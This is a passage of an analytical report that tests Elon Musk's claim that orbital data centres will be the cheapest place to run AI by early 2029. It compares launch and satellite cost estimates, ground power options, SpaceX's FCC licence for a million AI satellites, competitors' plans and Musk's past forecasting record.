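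Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also used SpaceX's record to forecast a slower fall in launch prices. Since SpaceX's first rocket, its price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% each time the total mass launched doubled. If that continues and Starship flies about 180 times a year, prices would fall below $200 per kilogram around 2035. With 70% fewer flights, they would be around $300. This forecast may be too pessimistic, because full reuse would be a bigger change than anything in the record, but it's a useful check on forecasts that assume everything works the first time.

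### What about the buildings and the satellites?

Computing in orbit saves the cost of land, buildings, chillers and grid connections, as well as electricity. But SpaceX has to pay for solar panels, radiators, thrusters and lasers.

Turyshev combines these in a formula:

(L + B) × m ≤ C

L is the launch cost per kilogram, B is the cost of building the satellite per kilogram, and m is its mass per kilowatt. C is the cost per kilowatt of the building, cooling and power equipment on the ground, excluding the computers. He puts C at $10,000 to $40,000. A forecast by the property firm JLL, which New Space Economy cites, is near the bottom of that range, at $11,300 per kilowatt for the basic building, excluding land.

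At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, building and launching the satellite could cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total. The cost of ground stations and operations would lower that limit. At AI1's 14.3 kilograms per kilowatt, the limit would rise to $700 to $2,800. So whether SpaceX can build AI1 that light matters about as much as the price of launches.

The formula favors orbit in one way, by comparing the whole cost of a building that lasts for decades with the cost of a satellite that lasts about five years. Forethought's model avoids this by counting only a quarter of the building's cost. It estimates that everything except the computers, including electricity and staff, would cost about $12,000 per kilowatt over five years on the ground. Spread over AI1's mass, that would leave $840 per kilogram for building and launching the satellite.

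Failures reduce this allowance, because a dead chip in orbit also wastes its share of the panels and radiators. Forethought assumes that satellites lose 9% of their computing each year, so operators would have to buy about 38% more of everything except chips. This lowers the allowance from $840 to about $610 per kilogram. If launches cost $140 per kilogram, SpaceX would have to build the satellite, without its computers, for about $470 per kilogram.

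Industry estimates usually put the cost of a recent Starlink satellite at around $1 million, or well over $1,000 per kilogram. SpaceX would therefore have to cut the cost per kilogram by more than half. It might manage this in the long run, since a mass-produced car costs only about $20 per kilogram. But cars are cheap because factories make millions of them, and SpaceX won't have made many AI1s by early 2029.

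Turyshev is more pessimistic about ageing. He calculates that losing 10% of satellites a year raises the cost of each unit of computing by 27% over five years. If chips on the ground also improve by 20% a year, the extra cost rises to 93%. The 93% figure overstates orbit's disadvantage, because chips on the ground become outdated too, although the owner of a data centre can replace them and keep using the rest of the building.

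Robots could in theory do the same in orbit, but according to Tomaswick, Turyshev's later work finds that replacing only the computers would cut the cargo by 43% and the cost of each calculation by just 10%, because the chips are so expensive. Replacing the chips but keeping the old memory and networking would be worse than replacing all the computing hardware, because the old parts would slow the new chips down and make each calculation cost 15% more.

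### What do other cost estimates find?

Forethought's study is the most useful for testing Musk's date because it adds up the total cost of a gigawatt over five years. Every scenario in the table includes $25.6 billion for computers.

| Scenario | Cost | Compared with the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ground, on the grid | $37.6 billion | – |
| Ground, solar with gas backup | $36.8 billion | 2% less |
| Ground, off the grid with full battery storage | $42.5 billion | 13% more |
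| Orbit, launches at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | 28% more |
| Orbit, launches at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion | 7% less |
| Orbit, launches at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion | 19% less |

The two cheaper orbital scenarios also assume computers that are 17% and 54% lighter. In May 2026, Forethought thought orbit could compete with that year's ground data centres in three to five years, between 2029 and 2031, if Starship stays on schedule. It doubted that orbit would hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030.

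Turyshev's later paper is less favourable. Tomaswick reports that it finds computing in orbit would cost 19 to 29% more than on the ground at current electricity prices, even with launches at $100 per kilogram. The costs would be equal only if electricity cost about 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than three times what large users pay in states like Texas. Even in California, industrial users pay about 21 cents.

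The consultancy Bain estimates that 100 megawatts of computing capacity in orbit would today cost about 50% more per kilowatt than on the ground, and thinks orbit could start to become cheaper by the mid-2030s. BCG, another consultancy, puts the present cost at 2.5 to 3 times that of the ground, falling to about 1.5 times over the next decade. It still expects satellites to take 10 to 15% of the AI data centre market by 2040, because some customers will pay extra, for instance to process data that must not cross national borders.

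These ratios depend heavily on the price of chips. Futurum's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* (2026) puts the cost excluding chips at $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, a ratio of more than four. Adding Forethought's $26 per watt for computers to both lowers the ratio to 2.4, close to BCG's. Adding $100 per watt instead, which Futurum expects Nvidia's next systems to approach, lowers it to 1.5, the same as Bain's.

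More expensive chips don't reduce the extra cost of computing in orbit, which would still be $58 per watt, or $58 billion for a gigawatt. Futurum argues that they make orbit more attractive, and they do make the extra cost easier to bear.

The highest estimate comes from Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data centre energy, who said in November that data centres in space could cost up to 100 times as much as on Earth, according to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*. This is hard to reconcile with the other estimates, including the one by Google's researchers. It might be true of small, custom-built satellites like those flying today, but it can't be true of mass-produced ones, because the chips cost the same in both places and make up most of the cost of a data centre on Earth.

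The table sets the main estimates beside Musk's forecast.

| Estimate | What it compares | Launch price at parity | Year of parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Cost of AI computing | "Low" | August 2028 to February 2029 |
| Forethought | Whole cost over five years | About $100 per kg | 2029 to 2031 |
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | Launches against electricity only | About $200 per kg | About 2035 |
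| Bain | Whole cost | – | Mid-2030s |
| Turyshev, first paper | Launches and satellites against ground buildings and equipment | $250 to $1,000 per kg, including the satellite | No date |
| Turyshev's later paper | Whole cost | Dearer than the ground even at $100 per kg | No date |
| BCG | Whole cost | – | Not in the next decade |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say theirs is not a full economic analysis. They find that at $200 per kilogram, launching a Starlink-like satellite costs about $810 per kilowatt for each year of its life. Power for American data centres costs $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt per year. Orbit could therefore save money where electricity is expensive, but this comparison leaves out the cost of the satellite itself.

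The other studies are rough too. *Deep Tech to Space* (2026) notes that a full comparison, including what customers would pay for the service, still needs to be done. Most of the disagreement comes from assumptions about satellites that nobody has built.

SpaceX told investors in its stock market filing that orbital data centres might never be commercially viable (Wang, April 2026, *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*), although such warnings are routine in these filings.

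### Is it worth paying more to start sooner?

All these estimates assume that a company on the ground can get electricity. Musk told Patel that it often can't. If a chip would otherwise sit in a warehouse for years, the company has to compare orbit with earning nothing from the chip, rather than with running it on the ground at normal electricity prices.

Rental prices give a rough value for the lost time. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses a rent of $2.40 an hour for an H100, or about $21,000 a year. It treats this as a minimum value, because a company that can't earn that much from using a chip itself could rent it to someone else. The paper's design provides 131 megawatts per 100,000 chips, or 1.31 kilowatts each, so a year's delay costs about $16,000 per kilowatt.

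Newer chips rent for more. The B200 rented for $6.01 an hour in mid-October, or about $53,000 a year. If it needs about 2 kilowatts including cooling, a year's delay costs about $26,000 in lost rent per kilowatt.

A large contract points to a similar value. The AI company Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing shows its AI infrastructure*. The article's figures imply about 500 megawatts, which would make the rent about $30,000 per kilowatt a year. (It also calculates that SpaceX earned back its investment in about a month, but it uses a building cost of $2.7 million per megawatt, which can't include the chips.)

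The next table shows how much sooner a data center in orbit would have to start running than one on the ground for the extra rent to cover its extra cost. It uses Forethought's figure of $37,600 per kilowatt for the cost on the ground and assumes a year's rent is $16,000 to $26,000 per kilowatt.

| Extra cost of orbit | Per kilowatt | Head start needed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 to 29% (Turyshev's later paper, launches at $100 per kg) | $7,000 to $11,000 | 3 to 8 months |
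| 50% (Bain, today) | $19,000 | 9 to 14 months |
| 150 to 200% (BCG, today) | $56,000 to $75,000 | 2 to 5 years |

This is the strongest case for Musk. If Starship reaches $100 per kilogram and orbit can open even eight months before a site on the ground, orbit's 25% higher cost matters little. Even at Bain's estimate of today's costs, a head start of about a year would be enough. Philip Johnston, who runs Starcloud, says in Sequoia Capital's *Greetings, Earthlings* that each new data centre on Earth costs more than the last because developers use up the easy places to build power plants. If he's right, orbit only has to beat the next site on the ground, which will cost more than the average site.

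However, waiting would in some cases cost less than this calculation suggests. A company that already owns idle chips loses the full rent, but one that expects the delay can buy its chips later. It would then lose only the profit, roughly $8,000 to $19,000 per kilowatt at these rents, and would get newer chips. Rents would also fall if enough new power, in orbit or on the ground, ended the shortage.

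### Could the same money buy faster power on Earth?

The main problem with Musk's argument is that it justifies expensive power on Earth as well as in orbit. A company willing to pay thousands of dollars more per kilowatt to start early can buy solar panels, batteries, gas engines or fuel cells without waiting for Starship.

Newkirk and colleagues worked out which power supply a company should choose if it values time this way. They compared a grid connection, an on-site gas plant, and solar with batteries at sites across the United States. For each, they added the rent lost while the chips have no power to the cost of building and running the supply, then divided the total by the electricity the supply would deliver. They assumed that solar with batteries takes 24 months, a gas plant about four years including the wait for turbines, and a grid connection two and a half to five years, depending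 on the state.

With lost rent included, solar was the cheapest option in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. Without it, solar was rarely the cheapest. If a gas plant took only three years, solar would still be cheapest in about 55% of locations and gas in 35%. At the typical location, solar is cheaper than the grid if an hour of an H100 is worth more than $1.61.

In West Texas, their solar design costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, almost four times the 7 cents assumed above. Over five years, it would add about $8,800 per kilowatt, or four to seven months of lost rent, which is worth paying to avoid a wait of several years. The design sends the panels' direct current straight to the servers. Converting it to alternating current first would raise the cost to 33 cents.

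Turyshev's later paper finds that at $100 per kilogram, computing costs the same in orbit as on the ground when ground electricity costs 25 cents. Solar in West Texas costs slightly more. If Starship meets its target and a company's only other option is solar with batteries, orbit would be about as cheap as one of the better sites on Earth. Orbit would be much cheaper than cloudier sites, such as a foggy one in northern California where Newkirk and colleagues put the cost of solar at 61 cents.

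But very few companies are limited to solar and batteries. The 27 cents is so high because the site needs enough panels and batteries to run through its cloudiest days, which is far more than it uses most of the year. A battery for one night and some gas engines for bad weather would cost much less. The $7.7 billion of panels and batteries from the start of this section comes to about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour at 7% interest, excluding the engines. Forethought likewise finds that solar with gas backup is slightly cheaper than the grid.

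Orbit is also unlikely to be faster by Musk's deadline. If a developer orders solar panels and batteries now and 24 months is realistic, its data centre will open in December 2028, two months before that deadline. SpaceX's first AI1 satellite is due to fly in late 2027 at the earliest. To offer a real head start, the company would have to go from one satellite to thousands in about a year and cut launch costs by more than 90%.

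Computing in orbit would have a better chance of competing if solar projects on Earth take much longer than 24 months. Tariffs could delay the panels, and local opposition could stop both the solar farm and the data centre. Even then, a company could build in another state or country, and most would probably try that before paying to launch a data centre into orbit.

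## How far have the orbital plans got, and how well do Musk's dates hold?

The FCC approved Starmind, SpaceX's constellation of a million AI satellites, on 25 November 2026, but SpaceX hasn't launched any of them yet. It plans to fly the first, called AI1, in late 2027, little more than a year before Musk's deadline for orbit to be the cheapest place for AI. Meanwhile, it is adding computing on the ground as fast as it can. Musk is often right about what SpaceX can build, but he usually expects it too soon, especially on a large scale.

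### How did SpaceX get its licence?

SpaceX applied to the FCC on 30 January 2026, and the FCC opened the application to public comment five days later. SpaceX asked to use altitudes from 500 to 2,000 kilometres. It also asked the FCC to waive the usual deadlines for launching satellites and the bond that a company loses if it misses them. The FCC sets these deadlines so that companies can't hold on to radio frequencies that others want.

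The FCC also normally reviews competing requests for the same frequencies together. SpaceX wanted to skip this step, arguing that it couldn't shut anyone out because it wasn't asking for priority over other users of the band.

The approval took about ten months, and SpaceX got most of what it wanted. The FCC postponed part of its decision and lowered the maximum altitude to 1,002 kilometres, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). The lower limit probably didn't affect SpaceX's plans, since a sample layout it gave the FCC in March also stopped at 1,002 kilometres.

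CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* reports that the satellites may use radio only for backup and emergencies, and that SpaceX has to stop any transmission that causes harmful interference. The licence lasts 15 years from the date SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works.

The FCC kept the deadlines but made them very generous. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that every satellite is an AI1 running 120 kilowatts of computing.

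| Deadline | Satellites in operation | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | 0.00012 GW |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 12 GW |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 60 GW |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 120 GW |

SpaceX has 12 years to launch half of its satellites and 14 to launch them all, compared with the usual six and nine. Even these deadlines may not be final. Ars Technica's *FCC lifts looming deadline for Amazon Leo satellite broadband constellation* (2026) reports that the FCC waived its requirement that Amazon launch half of its 3,232 internet satellites by July 2026, when Amazon was clearly going to miss that date.

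The size of the constellation is more informative than the deadlines, which are legal limits and don't show that SpaceX expects to be slow. The million satellites would total about 120 GW, while Musk expects SpaceX to launch "a few hundred gigawatts" every year by 2031. Launching 300 GW a year would take 2.5 million AI1 satellites.

The real total could be lower than 120 GW. The March layout puts half of the satellites in orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator, where they would spend roughly a third of their time in the Earth's shadow. If their chips paused in the shadow, the constellation would average about 100 GW.

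However, the licence limits the number of satellites but not their power. SpaceX told the FCC that it plans several versions of the hardware, and later ones could be much bigger than AI1. It can also apply for more satellites. So the licence doesn't rule out Musk's forecast, but SpaceX hasn't yet asked for permission to launch enough AI1 satellites to come close to it.

### What did the objectors say?

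Astronomers have objected the loudest. In July, European astronomers urged the FCC to block plans, led by SpaceX's, for a total of 1.7 million satellites, according to Raw Story's *Astronomers sound the alarm over Elon Musk's satellite plan* (2026). Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that the American Astronomical Society was "disheartened and dismayed" by the FCC's approval of SpaceX's plan and said it would undermine decades of federal spending on telescopes.

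SpaceX had answered its critics in March in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). It set a goal of making the satellites no brighter than magnitude 7, a limit that astronomers recommend. A satellite at that magnitude is slightly too faint to see without binoculars. It still leaves a streak on a long exposure, but astronomers can correct for it more easily than for a brighter one. Nobody can check whether AI1 meets the goal until one flies.

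Space debris specialists worry about collisions. SpaceX replied that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 kilometres. It got this figure by drawing a tube one kilometre wide around each orbit and adding up their volumes. The arithmetic is right, but the figure is a poor measure of collision risk, because satellites move at about 7.5 kilometres a second and anything else at the same altitude keeps crossing their paths.

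The sample layout has 44 rings around the Earth in sun-synchronous orbits, each with more than 11,000 satellites spaced about four kilometres apart. Nearly 500,000 satellites, including those in tilted orbits, would share a layer only 58 kilometres thick. If they were all as large as AI1, a piece of debris in that layer would hit one roughly once a year unless the satellites moved out of its way.

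SpaceX is good at steering its satellites away from collisions. It said in March that only one of its more than 10,000 satellites in orbit was dead. At that rate, a million satellites would include about 100 dead ones. But most Starlinks fly at around 500 kilometres, where the thin air drags a dead satellite down within a few years. At 1,000 kilometres, an ordinary satellite can stay up for centuries. AI1 would come down sooner because its big panels would catch more air, though probably not soon enough to make failures harmless.

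The FCC has yet to approve SpaceX's debris plan for satellites above 600 kilometres, and it postponed a decision on letting SpaceX leave some old satellites in space instead of burning them up in the atmosphere. All 998,240 satellites in the March layout are above 600 kilometres, so SpaceX can't build the constellation it described until the FCC approves the plan. SpaceX can start lower, since the licence covers orbits from 500 kilometres up.

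Environmental groups also asked what a million satellites would do to the atmosphere when they burn up. SpaceX promised to launch in phases and adjust its plans if measurements showed harm. It also argued that the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes US agencies study the effects of their decisions, doesn't apply in space.

The FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy are outside its jurisdiction. Grossman's *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (2026) reports that Earthjustice, an environmental law group, accused the agency of failing to consider them. Astronomers make the stronger objection that no other agency considers these effects when licensing satellites. The Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, but nobody has to decide whether it is acceptable for a million satellites to burn up in the atmosphere.

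Amazon, its sister company Blue Origin and the satellite operator Viasat, which all have an obvious commercial interest, raised similar concerns about crowding. Amazon warned of a "wall of satellites" that would get in the way of other companies' launches. SpaceX called this absurd because its 10,000 Starlinks hadn't caused such a problem, but Starmind would have 100 times as many satellites.

SpaceX also mocked Amazon for calling the plan both unrealistic and a threat to competition. Both criticisms could be true, since a licence for a million satellites might discourage rivals even if SpaceX launches only a few thousand. The rivals won limits on SpaceX's use of radio but had little hope of more from the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, who had publicly told Amazon in March to worry about its own late satellites.

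### When will the first AI satellites fly?

SpaceX plans to test some of the technology on Starlink satellites before launching the first AI1s in late 2027. Even if SpaceX keeps to that schedule, the oldest AI1 will be little more than a year old in February 2029, the latest date for Musk's 36-month claim. That will be too early to know whether a satellite will work for about five years, as every estimate of the AI1's cost assumes.

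In February 2029, SpaceX could still have a good case that orbit was likely to become the cheapest place for AI soon, if satellites and launches were cheap by then and few chips had failed in the first year. But Earth would still be cheaper for a company that needed a gigawatt of computing that month.

Starlink's early history suggests how long the next steps might take. SpaceX launched two test satellites in February 2018 and the first batch of 60 in May 2019, then opened the service to the public in October 2020. If AI1 also takes 32 months to go from first flight to regular service, customers will be able to use it from about mid-2030.

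AI satellites also have to be very numerous to matter. A fleet of AI1s as large as today's Starlink network would provide about 1.3 GW of computing, less than the 1.7 GW that SpaceX already had on the ground in September.

SpaceX warned investors that orbital data centres might never be commercially viable, which was much more cautious than anything Musk said on the podcast. Such warnings are routine, but investors can sue over a misleading filing, and the company evidently didn't want them to rely on his forecast.

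### What is SpaceX building on the ground?

Most of SpaceX's AI business is conventional. The company runs data centres around Memphis, uses them for its own models, and rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic alone pays $15 billion a year.

SpaceX hopes to add 10 GW in 2027, almost six times what it had running in September.

This forecast looks optimistic too. Microsoft's GPUs cost about $25 billion per gigawatt, so the chips for 10 GW would cost roughly $250 billion at the same rate. SpaceX could afford that only if lenders or customers paid for much of it. The generators Musk is buying and the permanent plant in Southaven might together supply 4 to 5 GW of the power needed, and the rest would have to come from the grid or from deals that SpaceX hasn't announced.

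SpaceX will probably spend comparatively little on orbital computing in 2027. At about $3.5 million a rack, the computers for 100 AI1 satellites would cost $350 million, less than a seven-hundredth of what the chips for 10 GW would cost. SpaceX would want its largest investments in orbit anyway, because Starship also launches Starlinks and the planned solar and chip factories could supply data centres on Earth.

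Musk could believe his forecast and still build on the ground, though some critics take the building as proof that he doesn't believe it. He said on Cheeky Pint that his companies would need more power on the ground before the satellites were ready, and a chip installed in 2027 can pay for itself long before 2029. The high rents SpaceX charges also support his view that chips with power are scarce.

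But the plans weaken his claim that AI can't grow much more on Earth. If one company can add 10 GW in a year, AI's power use on Earth is still well below its limit. Even 5 GW would be a large expansion.

The turbine-blade foundry in Texas is harder to explain as a temporary measure. A new foundry probably takes several years to reach mass production, so most of its blades would go into gas turbines after February 2029. SpaceX would have little reason to make them for AI if it were sure orbit would be "by far the cheapest" place by then. It may expect to need every source of power it can get, or want a backup in case the satellites are late. Either motive would be sensible, but neither fits well with the confidence Musk expressed.

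A better test will come in 2028, when SpaceX has to decide which data centres to open in 2029 and 2030. If it is still ordering large ones on the ground for those years, it probably expects them to be competitive with orbital ones.

### Who else is putting AI in orbit?

Smith reports that the Secure World Foundation, which works to keep space usable, lists nine companies with plans for orbital data centres, five of them American. The FCC has approved only SpaceX's plan so far. Blue Origin objected to SpaceX's application in early March and applied for its own constellation later that month.

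| Project | Plan | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud, US | Up to 88,000 satellites | First Nvidia H100 in orbit since November 2025 |
| Google's Suncatcher, US | Clusters of satellites carrying its own AI chips | Two test satellites planned for early 2027 |
| Blue Origin's Project Sunrise, US | Up to 51,600 satellites | Applied to the FCC in March 2026 |
| Three-Body Computing Constellation, China | 2,800 satellites | First 12 launched in May 2025 |
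| Beijing orbital data centre, China | More than 1 GW | Large-scale construction from 2031 to 2035 |
| ASCEND, Europe | 1 GW | 2050 |

China has already put its first 12 computing satellites into orbit, but they are very different from AI1. They mainly process data collected in space, such as images of the Earth, so that they don't have to send all of it to the ground. This is useful with only a few kilowatts of power. Because the data start out in space, it can be useful even if computing costs more in orbit than in a data centre on the ground.

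The Beijing project is closer to Musk's idea. Its planners want a gigawatt of computing in a dawn-dusk orbit 700 to 800 kilometres up, almost the same height as many of SpaceX's satellites. They expect to reach a gigawatt by about 2035, four years after Musk hopes to be launching hundreds of gigawatts a year.

The interest from so many competitors is decent evidence that the idea is technically sound, but much weaker evidence for Musk's dates, because the competitors mostly expect it to take longer. Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon and Blue Origin, said in October 2025 that data centres in space would cost less than those on Earth within "the next couple of decades". Sundar Pichai of Google said soon afterwards that data centres in space might seem normal in about a decade. Both men would gain from an earlier date. But neither has a rocket as advanced as Starship, and they may be judging partly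 by what their own companies can do.

### Has Musk changed his forecast?

Each forecast in the table is for when orbit will be the cheapest place to run AI. Musk brought his date forward by almost two years in the winter of 2025 to 2026, and has changed it little since.

| Where he made it | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| US-Saudi Investment Forum, November 2025 | Within five years, perhaps four | November 2029 to November 2030 |
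| A post on X, December 2025 | In less than three years | By December 2028 |
| Davos, 22 January 2026 | Two years, three at the latest | January 2028 to January 2029 |
| Statement on the xAI merger, 2 February 2026 | Two to three years | February 2028 to February 2029 |
| Cheeky Pint, 5 February 2026 | 36 months, maybe 30 | August 2028 to February 2029 |

It is hard to see what he learned between November and December that could have taken two years off the forecast. Starship didn't fly between October 2025 and May 2026, and SpaceX hadn't yet shown a design for the satellite. He may have become more pessimistic about power on the ground, which would also bring the date forward. Reports that SpaceX was preparing to go public also appeared in December.

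His forecasts of how much capacity would be launched also grew. In November 2025 he wrote that Starship could deliver 100 GW a year within four to five years, "if we can solve the other parts of the equation". Three months later he expected a few hundred gigawatts a year in five years, and he no longer stated that condition.

SpaceX presented AI1 in June and now has a date for the first flights. In August Musk said gas would be needed for some years to supplement solar power, and by November he was talking about 10 GW on the ground in 2027. This doesn't contradict the 36-month claim, but the near-term plans have become more concrete for Earth than for orbit.

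### How good are Musk's forecasts?

Musk is well known for missing his own deadlines, but also for succeeding at things that experts had said wouldn't work. The table compares some of his best-known forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon Heavy, a large rocket, flies | 2011 | 2013 | February 2018 |
| Starlink starts service | January 2015 | About 2020 | October 2020 |
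| A Tesla drives itself across the US | October 2016 | End of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| Two cargo ships land on Mars | 2017 | 2022 | None has left yet |
| More than a million Tesla robotaxis | April 2019 | 2020 | First paying passengers in June 2025, in a small fleet with a Tesla employee in each car |
| Starship reaches orbit | September 2019 | About March 2020 | September 2026 |

Starship is the most relevant example because the orbital plan depends on it. Musk hoped it would reach orbit in about six months, but it took seven years. That gap slightly exaggerates the delay, because SpaceX deliberately kept several earlier flights just short of orbit. But SpaceX also changed the design several times and lost many rockets in tests, and it still has to show that it can fly the same ship twice.

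Self-driving cars are the worst example of Musk missing his dates, but they are less relevant to the orbital plans. Tesla had to solve an open research problem, and nobody knew how hard it was. AI1 mostly requires SpaceX to make known technology lighter and cheaper, which it has done before.

The reusable Falcon 9 is the best argument for taking Musk seriously. In 2013 an executive at Arianespace, then the leader in commercial satellite launches, said SpaceX was selling "a dream". SpaceX landed a booster in December 2015 and reused one in March 2017. It now lands and reuses boosters several times a week, and no other company launches nearly as often.

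Cheap reuse hasn't made launches much cheaper for customers, though. SpaceX listed a Falcon 9 flight at $62 million in 2016 and lists it at about $74 million now, which is only slightly less after inflation. SpaceX kept most of the saving as profit. That could be a problem for other companies that want to put AI in orbit on SpaceX's rockets, but not for Starmind, since SpaceX will be its own customer.

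Starlink was also a risky idea. Several companies had tried to build large satellite networks in the 1990s, and most went bankrupt. Musk said in January 2015 that the service would start in about five years, and he was off by less than a year. But Starlink had about 9 million subscribers at the end of 2025, far below the more than 40 million projected for that year in internal forecasts that leaked to the press in 2017.

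In 2024, Musk's AI company installed the first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus, its Memphis data centre, in 122 days, when a data centre of that size usually took years. It could do this partly because Musk found an empty factory and brought in gas turbines without waiting for permits, shortcuts he can't take in orbit.

Musk's forecasts hold up best when one of his companies controls the whole project and has to make something work for the first time. They hold up less well when they involve large numbers, such as a million robotaxis or 40 million subscribers. This record weakens the five-year claim, which is almost entirely about large numbers. It weakens the 36-month claim somewhat less, but that claim also depends on large numbers, because a satellite becomes cheap only when a factory makes thousands of them.

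His past delays allow a rough correction. If the 36 months stretch as little as Starlink's five years did, orbit would become the cheapest place for AI in mid-2029. If they roughly triple, as Falcon Heavy's schedule did, it would happen around 2035, close to the mid-2030s dates that Bain and Google's researchers reached by different methods. Starship's delay would put it in the 2060s, so the method is not very reliable.

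### Does Musk's financial interest matter?

Musk had more financial incentive than usual to sound optimistic in February. SpaceX had just bought xAI in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, and it sold shares to the public four months later. A rocket company and an AI company have little obvious reason to merge unless AI is going to space. If investors believed that move would happen soon, they would pay more for the shares, and Musk is the largest shareholder.

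An early date also helps SpaceX recruit engineers, who want to join a project that will fly soon, and makes suppliers more willing to expand, because SpaceX expects to buy a lot. The FCC may have approved Starmind more readily because Carr saw it as a way to extend America's lead in AI.

None of this shows that Musk was dishonest. He made equally optimistic forecasts about Mars when he had no shares to sell, and they probably damaged his credibility somewhat. He also appears to be acting on this forecast, by designing the satellite and building solar factories. His financial interest is a reason to give his confidence little weight and to look at what SpaceX has done. So far it has obtained a licence, designed a satellite and started to recover the ships that would launch it.
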